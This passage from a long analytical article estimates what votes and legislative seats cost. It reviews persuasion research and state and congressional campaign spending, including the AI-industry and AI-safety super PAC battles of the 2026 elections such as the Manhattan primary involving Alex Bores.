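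| Effect of wise government on existential risk | 5 points | Intuition |
| Congress's share of government influence | 10% | Intuition |
| Improvement in Congress from one member | 2% | Intuition |
| Multiplier for other routes | 2 | Intuition |

Neyman gave even odds that the true launch-day price lay between $40,000 and $170,000. He thought the price of a vote could easily be double or half his estimate, which would produce about that range. The second half of the calculation is much less certain. If each of its four factors were three times too high, the answer would be 81 times too high.

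The chain of estimates from seat to risk also reduces policy strength and reach to a few round numbers and has no separate term for whether a law survives. That omission matters less for a seat in Congress, whose laws no other legislature can preempt, than it would for a seat in Albany. The sign of the 2 percent is also open to dispute. One reader objected that Bores had praised AI innovation and might resist a ban on frontier development more firmly than an average Democrat. Someone who thinks only a ban would help could therefore give the seat a negative value, while someone who hopes for reporting rules and safety plans would value it highly.

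Contributions are public, so donating may also hurt a donor's job prospects, which a calculation in dollars leaves out. Neyman estimated a 50 percent chance that a present or future administration would screen job applicants by their donations. If one did, he thought a gift to Bores would keep an otherwise successful applicant from getting a federal job 20 percent of the time for technical researchers and 40 percent for governance researchers. He advised many junior policy researchers not to donate.

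### What experiments find about persuasion

Research offers some check on estimates of what a vote costs. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones. In the new experiments, a canvassing organization first recruited voters into what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Canvassers then gave some of them a political message and others an unrelated one, and later surveys compared the two groups.

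"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" gives a best estimate that contact within two months of a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800, and treats 1 in 175 as the most optimistic figure the evidence allows. Earlier contact often worked when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before the election. State races followed the same pattern. In one experiment on state legislative elections, early mail raised support by 3 points, but the gain had disappeared when researchers resurveyed the voters near election day. The same mail sent late had no clear effect.

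Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels. Most voters can tell whom to support from the party letter beside the name, and by autumn they have heard whatever else they care to know. Primaries and ballot measures offer no such label. The average effect per voter contacted was 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 points in primaries (−1.4 to 10.4), though the primary figure comes from only seven estimates. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, their canvassing partner produced a gain of 11 points after a week and 9 points just before the election, although by then the sample was too small to rule out chance. In a special election for Washington state's legislature that year, a 6-point gain had mostly faded by the time voting ended.

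A donor should therefore expect a dollar to have much more influence in primaries than in contests between the parties, whether for a statehouse or for Congress. In California, the top two primary finishers advance regardless of party. When both are Democrats, voters can't use party labels to choose between them in November either, so persuasion should work roughly as it does in a primary. Ballot measures are also promising because they have no party labels.

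General-election campaigns sometimes did much better when they ran experiments early in the year to find persuadable voters and then concentrated on them, though only a large and patient organization can work this way. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state, targeting by experiment produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition.

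### Television advertising in lower-profile races

The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw looked for smaller effects in a much larger dataset, covering more than 4,500 general election contests from 2000 to 2018. They tracked each county over time, allowing for statewide swings in each election. They also compared neighboring counties in the same state that were in different television markets and so saw different numbers of ads for the same candidates.

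| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad advantage | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points | $125 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 points | No estimate |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points | No estimate |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points | No estimate |

Voters can learn more from an ad when they know little about the candidate. In one set of surveys, 47 percent of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The large effect of ads in attorney general races is relevant to AI safety spending because attorneys general enforce state AI laws.

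These results differ from the finding of a zero average effect mostly in emphasis. A swing from a very large advertising deficit to a very large advantage moved a House race by only 0.9 points. Kalla and Broockman had just two television experiments from the last weeks of a general election, and neither was precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, Vavreck said that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race.

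Neyman's $300 per vote is somewhat higher than the figures for governor and Senate, which seems reasonable for an expensive city. Extending the pattern to state legislative races is riskier, because the study included none of them. Voters know even less about those candidates, which should make advertising more effective, but a broadcast ad in Los Angeles or New York reaches dozens of legislative districts and the campaign pays for all of them. Mail and online ads avoid that waste, but the television results do not show how well they work.

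### Whether early money causes success

Some research supports a multiplier for early money, but none of it yields a figure of 2 or 2.5. According to UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Money Signal* (2026), the political scientist Danielle Thomsen used more than four decades of data to find that early fundraising success brings candidates more donors and media attention, and later better committee assignments. *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (Bonica, 2016) describes early fundraising as a test campaigns must pass before others regard them as viable. In Bonica's data, the candidate who raised the most in a contested primary usually won. But donors like to back winners, so some of the causation probably runs the other way, a problem he acknowledges.

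Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress in Oregon shows how misleading the correlation can be. Outside groups spent $12.3 million to help Flynn, who had ties to effective altruism, and $1.7 million to help his main rival, Andrea Salinas. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* puts his share of the money at about 90 percent, which implies roughly an 85 percent chance of winning on Bonica's curve. But Salinas received about twice as many votes as he did. Only 2.5 percent of Flynn's itemized donations came from within the state, compared with 80 percent of hers. Early money seems to help by signaling that a candidate has support, and a large sum from one distant donor is a poor signal of that.

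### Why so little money is spent on politics

If influence is as cheap as some of these figures suggest, companies should have bought far more of it long ago. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) noted that candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending $2 trillion a year. Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit.

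"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) finds that contributions buy little. It reviews nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes how members of Congress vote. In about three cases out of four, the effect was statistically insignificant or the opposite of what donors would want. The paper also analyzes House members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. In the simplest version, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when the analysis compared each member only with their own scores in other years. The paper concludes that most giving is closer to charity or a hobby than to investment.

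This work predates super PACs and measured recorded votes in Congress. Contributions could still influence which bills a committee chair schedules or how an amendment is worded, and interest groups at the time spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions. Even so, the work suggests that donors get more from changing who holds a seat than from giving to the incumbent.

Ansolabehere and his colleagues estimated that an extra $100,000 in a typical House race changed the vote by no more than one point, at a time when the average race cost $810,000. Neyman's estimate is more conservative. At $300 per vote, $100,000 buys 0.4 points in a primary with 90,000 voters. The 30-point gap between the parties on business issues may not apply to AI. Both Leading the Future and Public First found candidates to support in each party, so a donor has to look at the particular candidates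 in a race to judge how much its outcome would affect policy.

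## What it costs to elect state legislators

A serious campaign for the California Assembly costs about $1 million. In the 2022 general election, incumbents raised an average of $1,131,955 and challengers $427,501, according to Ballotpedia's *These are the results in the top five most expensive California State* (2022). Candidates in the 78 contested districts raised a total of $108.3 million, or about $1.4 million per district. The most expensive race was in District 7, near Sacramento, where candidates raised $4.7 million. These figures exclude independent expenditures, which can be far larger than a campaign's own budget.

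Incumbents in safe seats can spend less. Transparency USA, which compiles campaign filings, lists three Democratic Assembly members (Gail Pellerin, Stephen Bennett and Liz Ortega) who raised about $420,000 each and spent between $409,000 and $739,000. Legislators with more power can raise more. According to Ballotpedia, Phil Ting, who chaired the Assembly's budget committee, raised $2.46 million for 2022, while members who chaired no committee averaged $1.06 million. But the chair of the appropriations committee, which can kill a bill on the suspense file, raised only $1.13 million.

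The best available average for the state Senate is older, from 2014. Shah (2015), in *What's the Cost of a Seat in the California State Legislature?*, found that Senate winners that year raised an average of $1,110,604, compared with $837,391 for Assembly winners. A Senate seat cost about a third more, but a senator serves four years instead of two and casts one of 40 votes instead of one of 80. Since a bill has to pass both chambers, a donor at those prices got more legislative power per dollar in the Senate.

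### New York, Nebraska and Utah

New York has no comparable published average, and campaign fundraising there varies widely. State Senator Jeremy Cooney raised $1.94 million and spent $1.90 million, apparently in the 2024 cycle, according to Transparency USA's *New York Finance Summary*. Assemblymember Dana Levenberg had raised about $90,000 by May 2024. In an Assembly primary in Queens that year, the challenger had $227,000 by mid-March, more than twice as much as the incumbent, Ron Kim. In addition to what candidates spend, the Senate Democrats' committee spent $11 million and the Assembly Democrats' committee spent $9.3 million.

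New York also gives public money to candidates who attract small donors. The state matches gifts of $250 or less to legislative candidates at rates from 8:1 to 12:1 (City & State, *Public campaign finance has been a success so far, report finds*, 2025), so a $250 gift brings in at least $2,000 more. Only gifts from district residents qualify. A national network of AI safety donors can't trigger the match itself, but it could help a candidate find local donors who can. Candidates who accept the match may still spend unlimited private money, according to the New York State Senate's *State Campaigns Are About to Rake in Public Dollars*, and super PACs can still spend against them.

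Nebraska's seats are much cheaper. Candidates' combined spending passed $100,000 in most of its 2022 legislative races, according to News From The States' *Most Nebraska legislative races in 2022 exceed $100,000 in spending*. Speaker John Arch spent $195,973 against an opponent who spent $10,380, and two senators who ran unopposed spent about $30,000 each. Spending is rising. Sanderford (2024) reported that five candidates had each raised over $100,000 in 2023, a year before the election, for seats that pay $12,000 a year. North Platte Post (2024) reported that by November 2024, Senator Rob Dover had spent $277,000 against a fellow Republican who had spent $175,000, and a Democrat in Lincoln had spent $331,000.

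The closest figure to a price for a Utah seat is about $48,000, which is the $5 million reported in the Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Utah lawmakers pulled in $5M in donations* divided among the state's 104 legislators. Some of that money had little to do with winning votes. Travel made up most of the nearly $73,000 that Senate President Stuart Adams spent in a year, including almost $3,000 at a French chateau. Utah and Nebraska have no contribution limits, so one person could pay for an entire campaign in either state.

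| Seat | Money raised or spent | Residents per district | Per resident | Per vote cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly, average incumbent, 2022 | $1,132,000 | 494,000 | $2.29 | $8 |
| California Senate, average winner, 2014 | $1,111,000 | 931,000 | $1.19 | $6 |
| New York Senate, Jeremy Cooney | $1,903,000 | 321,000 | $5.93 | $15 |
| Nebraska, Rob Dover, contested, 2024 | $277,000 | 40,000 | $6.92 | $14 |
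| Nebraska, Tom Brandt, unopposed, 2022 | $30,000 | 40,000 | $0.75 | $2 |
| Utah, average legislator | $48,000 | 63,000 | $0.76 | $2 |

(Residents come from the census. Votes are rough estimates: statewide general-election turnout divided by the number of districts. The Utah row averages the two chambers.)

Nebraska's seats are cheap because its districts are small. Per resident, Dover's campaign cost three times as much as the average California incumbent's. A California Senate seat looks expensive in total but cheap per resident, because the district has more people than a US House district. For someone who wants to change laws, the price per seat matters more, because each legislator's vote counts the same regardless of the district's population. But a law in California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, may have much greater reach than one in Nebraska, which could justify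 spending several times as much on a seat there.

The last column is an average over all votes cast and is much lower than the price of an added vote, which Neyman put at $300 in the Bores primary. Small electorates help a donor most when a race is close. George Dungan won his Nebraska seat in 2022 by 224 votes. At $300 each, another 225 votes for his opponent would have cost about $68,000, although nobody could have known beforehand that the race would be so close.

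Competition can make a seat expensive in any state. The John Locke Foundation found that North Carolina's legislative candidates spent more than $77.4 million in 2024, or about $455,000 for each of the 170 seats. Senator Terence Everitt spent over $4 million, about $19 per resident of his district. If a seat has been cheap because nobody contested it, it will probably cost more once a donor funds a challenger.

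### The $50 million in California

Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races in 2026, and at least nine Democrats backed by business groups won seats, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Two committees spent most of that money. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million, well above the roughly $10 million it had raised by the end of 2025. Their combined spending was 30 percent of all independent expenditures on legislative races, which implies a total of about $137 million.

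Only part of the $50 million was AI money. Airbnb was among the large spenders, and frontier AI is unlikely to be one of its main concerns in Sacramento. Wolffe (2026) reports in *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test* that both big committees said they wanted to counter labor unions, which disagree with business about much besides technology. Larsen is particularly hard to classify because his super PAC, You Can Push Back, supported Bores, yet in California he funded some of the same candidates as Meta and Google. Counting Grow California's $24 million as money against AI regulation is therefore a guess.

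Technology's share of outside money also depends on how it is defined. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) attributes at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in legislative races to Google, Meta and other tech interests. Dividing $50 million by the implied total gives 36 percent. The second figure measures spending instead of contributions and includes investors the first may have left out.

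Outside groups concentrated on swing districts where a Democrat faced a Republican and safely Democratic districts where two Democrats competed, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). The technology committees did much better in contests between Democrats. *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember, received $3.41 million in support from technology PACs and investors in the primary for Senate District 10 and knocked out two other candidates. He won the seat in November. But three Republicans backed by California Leads lost, including incumbents Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis.

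That pattern fits the persuasion experiments, in which effects were smallest where voters could rely on party labels. It is weak confirmation, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and the Republicans might have lost under any spending plan.

### Assembly District 67

District 67 covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April 2026, Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, expected to win one of the two places on the November ballot. The California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed her, and her campaign's polling showed her well ahead of the next Democrat, Mark Pulido, a member of the Cerritos city council.

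By 48 days before the primary, outside groups had spent more than $1 million supporting Pulido, more than in any other legislative race at that point, according to The Ballot Book's *Outside Money Is Pouring Into California's Primary. Here's Where It's Going*. Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. On Briceño's side, two local cardrooms, which are gambling businesses, spent $500,000. Pulido got through the primary and later won the seat.

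Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido advanced "because of the $10 million that was spent against me." A losing candidate has reason to think so, and the evidence that Briceño was ahead came from her own campaign, but the size of the spending makes her explanation plausible. Outside groups spent $9.2 million, or about $19 for every resident of an average Assembly district. The Ballot Book's *Election Results* shows roughly 117,000 votes in another Assembly primary, Marc Berman's in 2024. If turnout in District 67 was similar, the groups spent about $79 for each vote cast. At Neyman's $300 per added vote, $9.2 million would buy about 31,000 votes, more than a quarter of that total. The later millions surely bought fewer votes than the first, but even at three times the price, the money would have bought about 10,000 votes.

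The imbalance probably mattered too. Interest groups spent 18 times as much on Pulido's side as the cardrooms spent on Briceño's. Safety donors had no comparable committee to respond.

### Assembly District 12

Jackie Elward, a labor organizer and educator who joined the Rohnert Park city council in 2020, faced a similar opponent in District 12, north of San Francisco, and won. Her opponent in November was another Democrat, Marin County supervisor Eric Lucan. A super PAC backed by two Silicon Valley billionaires, a description that fits Grow California, spent nearly $4 million supporting Lucan, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

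Elward made the spending a campaign issue. KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* (2026) reports that she told volunteers before a day of canvassing that the race was about workers and corporations, and that a billionaire should not take over what they had built. Most of those volunteers belonged to unions, including sheet metal workers and school support staff. One political analyst said many voters had come to see big technology companies as "big bad boogeymen."

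Labor support alone can't explain why Elward won and Briceño lost, since both had it. Elward faced less than half as much outside money. The spending against her also began early enough to become a central subject of the campaign, while most of the money in District 67 arrived in the eight weeks before a June primary, when fewer people vote. Elward may simply have suited her district better. Two races aren't enough to separate these explanations, and Elward's victory does not show that the $4 million had no effect. It could have taken several points from her in a race she would otherwise have won easily.

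District 12 suggests that safety groups have a cheaper option than matching every industry dollar. A candidate with local volunteers may be able to use an opponent's funding against them. But a safety super PAC with donors from Anthropic would be open to the same attack, particularly in a district where it had no local allies.

### Texas, Illinois and Utah

Meta also backed candidates outside California, in Texas and Illinois, but no public tally appears to show how they fared. In Illinois, Meta's Democratic committee reported several rounds of spending in March, each no more than about $17,000 per race. An Illinois House district has about 109,000 residents, so each round came to at most 16 cents per resident. Because the known amounts are small, even wins by all four candidates would reveal little about Meta's influence on the results. The spending may have been more useful for introducing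 Meta to people likely to hold office anyway.

In Utah, by contrast, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia kept supporting AI safety rules after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He ran for the state Senate in 2026 and campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported after the June primaries that he had won, and he said he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate.

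The move gives Fiefia one of 29 votes in his chamber instead of one of 75. It also shows that a Republican can defy a Republican White House on AI and still win over Republican primary voters, at least in one Utah district. Axios gives no spending totals for either side, so the cost of the race is unclear. Fiefia may have overcome heavy industry spending, or the race may have drawn little outside money. The average Utah legislator receives $48,000 in campaign money, which suggests that a few donors could match a campaign like Fiefia's, but a contested Senate primary probably costs more than that average.

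### Why win rates mislead

In *State Legislature campaigns*, Christopher (2020) asked whether California's interest groups had got what they paid for in the 2020 election, and observed that spending $34 million "sure does help," citing a list of winners and losers. The real estate agents' lobby, for example, had supported Senator Scott Wiener, who won, and Senator Ling Ling Chang, who lost. Wiener's victory doesn't show whether the lobby's money was necessary. He later wrote SB 53, which shows how much one state legislator can matter to AI policy.

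A group's win rate depends on how often its candidates would have won without help and how much its help added. Suppose one group backs ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning, and its money raises each chance by 1 percentage point. It can expect 9.1 wins, of which its money added 0.1. Another group backs ten candidates who each have a 40 percent chance, and its money raises each chance by 10 points. It can expect only 5 wins, but its money added one of them, ten times as many as the first group's money added.

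Safe candidates are easy to find. In California, 67 of the 80 Assembly members ran for re-election in 2026. In New York in 2024, incumbents ran for all but 17 of 213 legislative seats, and only 18 of them faced a primary challenger, according to Ballotpedia's *Fewest open state legislative seats in New York since 2010* (2024). A committee that gave money to every New York incumbent with no primary opponent could have reported a high win rate without changing any result.

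Political analysts raised this objection to the technology committees' success, telling KQED that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe blue districts. The objection is only partly right, because a district that is certain to elect a Democrat may still have a competitive race between two Democrats. A donor who cares about AI policy can gain as much from choosing between them as from changing the seat's party. How impressive a win is depends on the candidate's chance before the committees spent their money. In District 67, the only evidence on that point suggests Pulido was behind, so his win is more impressive than a front-runner's win in an equally safe district.

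When the results are counted can also change how successful the spending looks. After the June primaries, KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* found that most of the industry's preferred candidates had lost in races up and down the ballot. In November, Wolffe reported that almost all the Democrats backed by the new committees had won their legislative races. The two reports are compatible because they cover different sets of races, but a tally of November winners can easily miss candidates backed by the same donors who lost in June.

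Dividing $50 million by nine winners gives $5.6 million per seat, but this is nearly useless as a price because some of the money went to losing candidates, some of the winners would have won without it, and nine is a minimum. A better estimate would start with independent polls or forecasts from before the spending began, then compare the results with those in similar districts where the committees spent nothing. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for these races.

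### Incumbents who were never attacked

The spending may have its largest effect on legislators who did not face it. A member of the California Assembly who saw $9.2 million spent in District 67 could reasonably decide, without hearing from a technology company, to weaken an AI bill or never introduce it. The committees have encouraged this caution. Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, said after the election that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028."

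Small changes of this kind could matter more than a single seat. Suppose the spending in District 67 made each of the other 79 Assembly members 2 percentage points less likely to vote for a strong AI bill. The bill would lose an expected 1.6 votes, more than the one vote at stake in the district. The 2-point figure is invented, and the true number could be zero or negative. A legislator could just as well conclude from Elward and Fiefia that opposing the industry wins elections.

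Unions, like technology companies, can frighten an incumbent. Early in the 2026 primary season, the only opposition spending in a California legislative race came from a committee sponsored by the state council of the Service Employees International Union, which attacked a Democrat in a safe seat near Bakersfield. Members who fear challenges from both unions and technology companies may avoid doing anything that would provoke either. If safety groups had a credible fund for state primaries, it might influence members in the same way, and most of the money could go unspent.

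California's term limits offer a way to test whether the 2026 spending intimidated incumbents. Legislators may serve 12 years in all, so those in their last term won't face another legislative primary, although some will want another office. If the spending did intimidate incumbents, support for AI bills should fall among members who can run again, relative to the change among members who can't. The legislature elected in November convenes on 7 December 2026, and its first votes on AI bills will come in 2027.

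## What it costs to elect members of Congress

In 2022, House winners spent about $2.8 million on average and Senate winners about $26.5 million, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. That makes a House seat two and a half times as expensive as a California Assembly seat, excluding spending by outside groups. For a fairer comparison that accounts for chamber size and term length, the last column below shows what it would cost, at these averages, to fill one percent of a chamber's seats for one year.

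| Chamber | Average campaign | Seats | Term | One percent of the votes for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | $2.8 million | 435 | 2 years | $6.1 million |
| US Senate | $26.5 million | 100 | 6 years | $4.4 million |
| California Assembly | $1.13 million | 80 | 2 years | $450,000 |
| California Senate | $1.11 million | 40 | 4 years | $110,000 |

(The Assembly figure is for incumbents in 2022, and the California Senate figure is for winners in 2014.)

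Even in the closest of these comparisons, Congress costs about ten times as much as California. A federal law would have to make up the difference by being stronger, applying more widely or being more likely to survive. The US Senate comes out cheaper than the House, even though its races are expensive. But these figures are average budgets, and a super PAC usually tries to tip a race that others are already funding. The AI networks' most expensive attempt to do this was in Manhattan.

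### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

The safely Democratic district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and its seat opened when Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. Eight candidates were on the ballot for the primary on 23 June 2026 (City & State, 2026). Four got most of the attention: Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, both members of the state Assembly; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a former Republican and prominent critic of President Trump. Lasher once worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

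*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told Axios that Bores had come within a few thousand votes of winning. If about 90,000 people voted, as Eric Neyman had expected, Bores's share was in the mid-thirties.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. The Bores campaign said the network had pledged $10 million to do so, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 19 February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million, and Public First entered the race with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Four months later, Brown,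 Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put the sums at $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him, plus a further $3.5 million that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen had pledged.

Some of the attack ads had little to do with AI rules. They criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had donated to Leading the Future. Bores said he had quit over Palantir's work on immigration enforcement.

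### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27.8 million, mainly because they include spending by different groups. The highest is from *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). It includes $8.15 million spent against Bores by Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, and $19.4 million spent for him by three committees. These were Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, Larsen's You Can Push Back, and Dream NYC, which started with a very large donation from a single Anthropic employee. Guardrails Alliance, which had pledged $250,000 for ads supporting Bores, probably accounts for most of the remaining $280,000 or so.

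Sledge's $21.3 million figure covers only the two big networks. Subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $13 million for Public First, which agrees with NOTUS's estimate. But Stan reports about $15 million from Public First and more than $8.1 million from its rival, or roughly $23 million together. Nobody appears to have explained the difference of almost $2 million. Committees list a large expenditure twice, first in a rapid notice and later in a periodic report, so trackers' totals can easily differ by that much if they remove duplicates differently.

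According to Rogelberg, former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher, which all these totals leave out. Adding it to Think Big's spending brings the total opposing Bores to about $18 million, close to the $19.7 million that outside groups spent for him. Bores led by more than two to one in AI money, but not in outside money as a whole.

### Neyman's forecast after the vote

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman expected the industry super PAC to enter the race whatever donors did, and it did so within weeks. He estimated $2 million in hostile spending for a less likely case, in which a successful fundraising launch provoked the super PAC into entering. Think Big spent four times that. The comparison is slightly unfair to Neyman, because for the likelier case he estimated only how much *more* the super PAC would spend in response to an extra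 $1 million for Bores, not its total spending.

A bigger omission was the friendly super PAC money. Neyman's original price of $300 per vote applied to the first few hundred thousand dollars given to a campaign. Spending $19.7 million obviously did not buy votes at that price, which would have meant about 66,000 votes in a primary where he expected 90,000 people to vote.

Neyman also assumed that a super PAC dollar was worth a quarter of an early campaign dollar. On that assumption, and at his launch-day price of $85,000 per percentage point, the $19.7 million in outside money for Bores should have raised his chance of winning by 58 points, and the money from Think Big and Bloomberg should have lowered it by 53. Applying that price to such large sums is crude, but the two effects nearly cancel, which may help explain why the outside money for Bores did not make him the favorite.

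Neyman estimated his odds at 20 percent in October and 30 percent in April, and prediction markets had him at 41 percent shortly before the vote. A narrow loss is unsurprising under any of these estimates, so it can't show which was right. The margin was too large for a typical donor's gift to have changed the result. Closing a gap of, say, 3,000 votes at Neyman's April estimate of $700 per vote would have cost $2.1 million, and probably more by June, when voters had already seen months of ads.

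### A narrow loss to a similar candidate

Leading the Future had paid for a campaign against Bores, and he lost. Its election-night statement did not name him, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate this way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Brad Carson, who runs Public First with Chris Stewart, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money AI safety groups could raise. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," said Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress.

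Calvin argued that the attack had made Bores a contender, because he was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The attack brought him publicity and, later, a great deal of money. But it began soon after he entered the race, when few voters had heard of him, and a capable candidate could have climbed from single digits without it. An Emerson College poll on 21 May had him level with Lasher, but no poll can show where he would have stood if both networks had stayed out of the race.

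Lasher's views make the contest a poor test of how AI money affects policy. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, promised to regulate AI in Congress, and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be taking his cues from them. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, suggested afterward that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

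The same point weakens the case for the safety side's spending, since the likely alternative to Bores had sponsored the same bill. Bores knew more about the subject and might have spent more time on it. It is doubtful that this was worth $19.7 million, unless the money was mainly meant to show other politicians that they would have help if the industry attacked them. The spending was more convincing as a demonstration of that support, since Public First and its allies outspent the attacker by more than two to one.

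The vote wasn't a referendum on AI either. Nguyen reports that Bores had never planned to center his campaign on AI safety, and that residents were just as concerned about affordability, Israel and opposing Trump. Groups supporting Bores may also have caused him some trouble. Schlossberg suggested that fake accounts were promoting Bores, and *Politico* reporters found at least eight new accounts posting in his favor. Evidence pointed to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

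### Cheaper primaries elsewhere

In open seats with less competition, a super PAC could become a candidate's main backer for well under $1 million. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober in Texas's 10th District, according to The Texas Tribune. That was nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf, and he won the nomination. Jessica Steinmann won the primary for another open Texas seat with $511,000 in support from the network. Both seats were likely to stay Republican, so the primary was the main contest.

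Public First spent on closer races. It put almost $480,000 into Carlos De La Cruz's campaign before the first round of the Texas primary, and he advanced to a runoff. It also supported Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her primary. Veronica Irwin, a reporter at Transformer, said that Public First was choosing candidates it liked and helping them win, while Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own."

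Leading the Future's candidates did not always win. By April, Transformer (2026) had recorded a loss in Illinois's 2nd District, where Think Big spent at least $313,000 supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and a win in the state's 8th, where it supported Melissa Bean. Few Illinois voters would have learned from the ads that AI was involved. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly ran ads about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, and only occasionally mentioned their industries. A candidate who wins on those themes will know who paid for the ads, but has no mandate from voters to loosen AI rules.

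The success rate also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. On election night, Tech Influence Watch scored the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs' earlier primary spending in 88 seats. The super PACs had achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their dollars had gone to the winning side, because the losses were concentrated in a few very expensive races. The share of dollars is more informative for a donor, though it still includes money spent on candidates who would have won anyway.

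Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* expected the industry to target him as well as Bores, because defeating two authors of AI safety bills would send a stronger message than defeating one. No comparable fight developed. More than three weeks after California's primary, Kovacevich told Rogelberg that New York's was still the only race in the country where both AI camps had fought each other. Wiener's race is therefore not a second test of the Manhattan strategy, however he did in the vote.

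In Utah, the two networks put more than $1.3 million into different House primaries in June. Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent nearly $880,000 on ads for Representative Celeste Maloy in the 3rd District, and Think Big reserved $450,000 of television time for former representative Ben McAdams in the Democratic primary in the 1st, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Opponents of both candidates made the money a campaign issue. Phil Lyman, a former state legislator running against Maloy, said of her supporters, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Nate Blouin, one of McAdams's rivals, accused billionaires of trying to buy the seat.

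Maloy had once been chief legal counsel to Stewart, Public First's co-founder, who said the group had interviewed her like any other candidate. As an incumbent, she would have been hard to beat even without the $880,000, so a victory would be little evidence of the money's effect. In a third Utah race, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator who had attacked his position on a huge proposed data center. Moore had stressed national security and asked for local communities to have a say over water, but had not opposed the project outright.

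### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future made its largest general election bet on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, as Stan reported. Earlier filings showed that Graham had received more than three times as much help from pro-AI groups as any other candidate (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Andrews ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and presenting her as more interested in a data center than in the cost of living.

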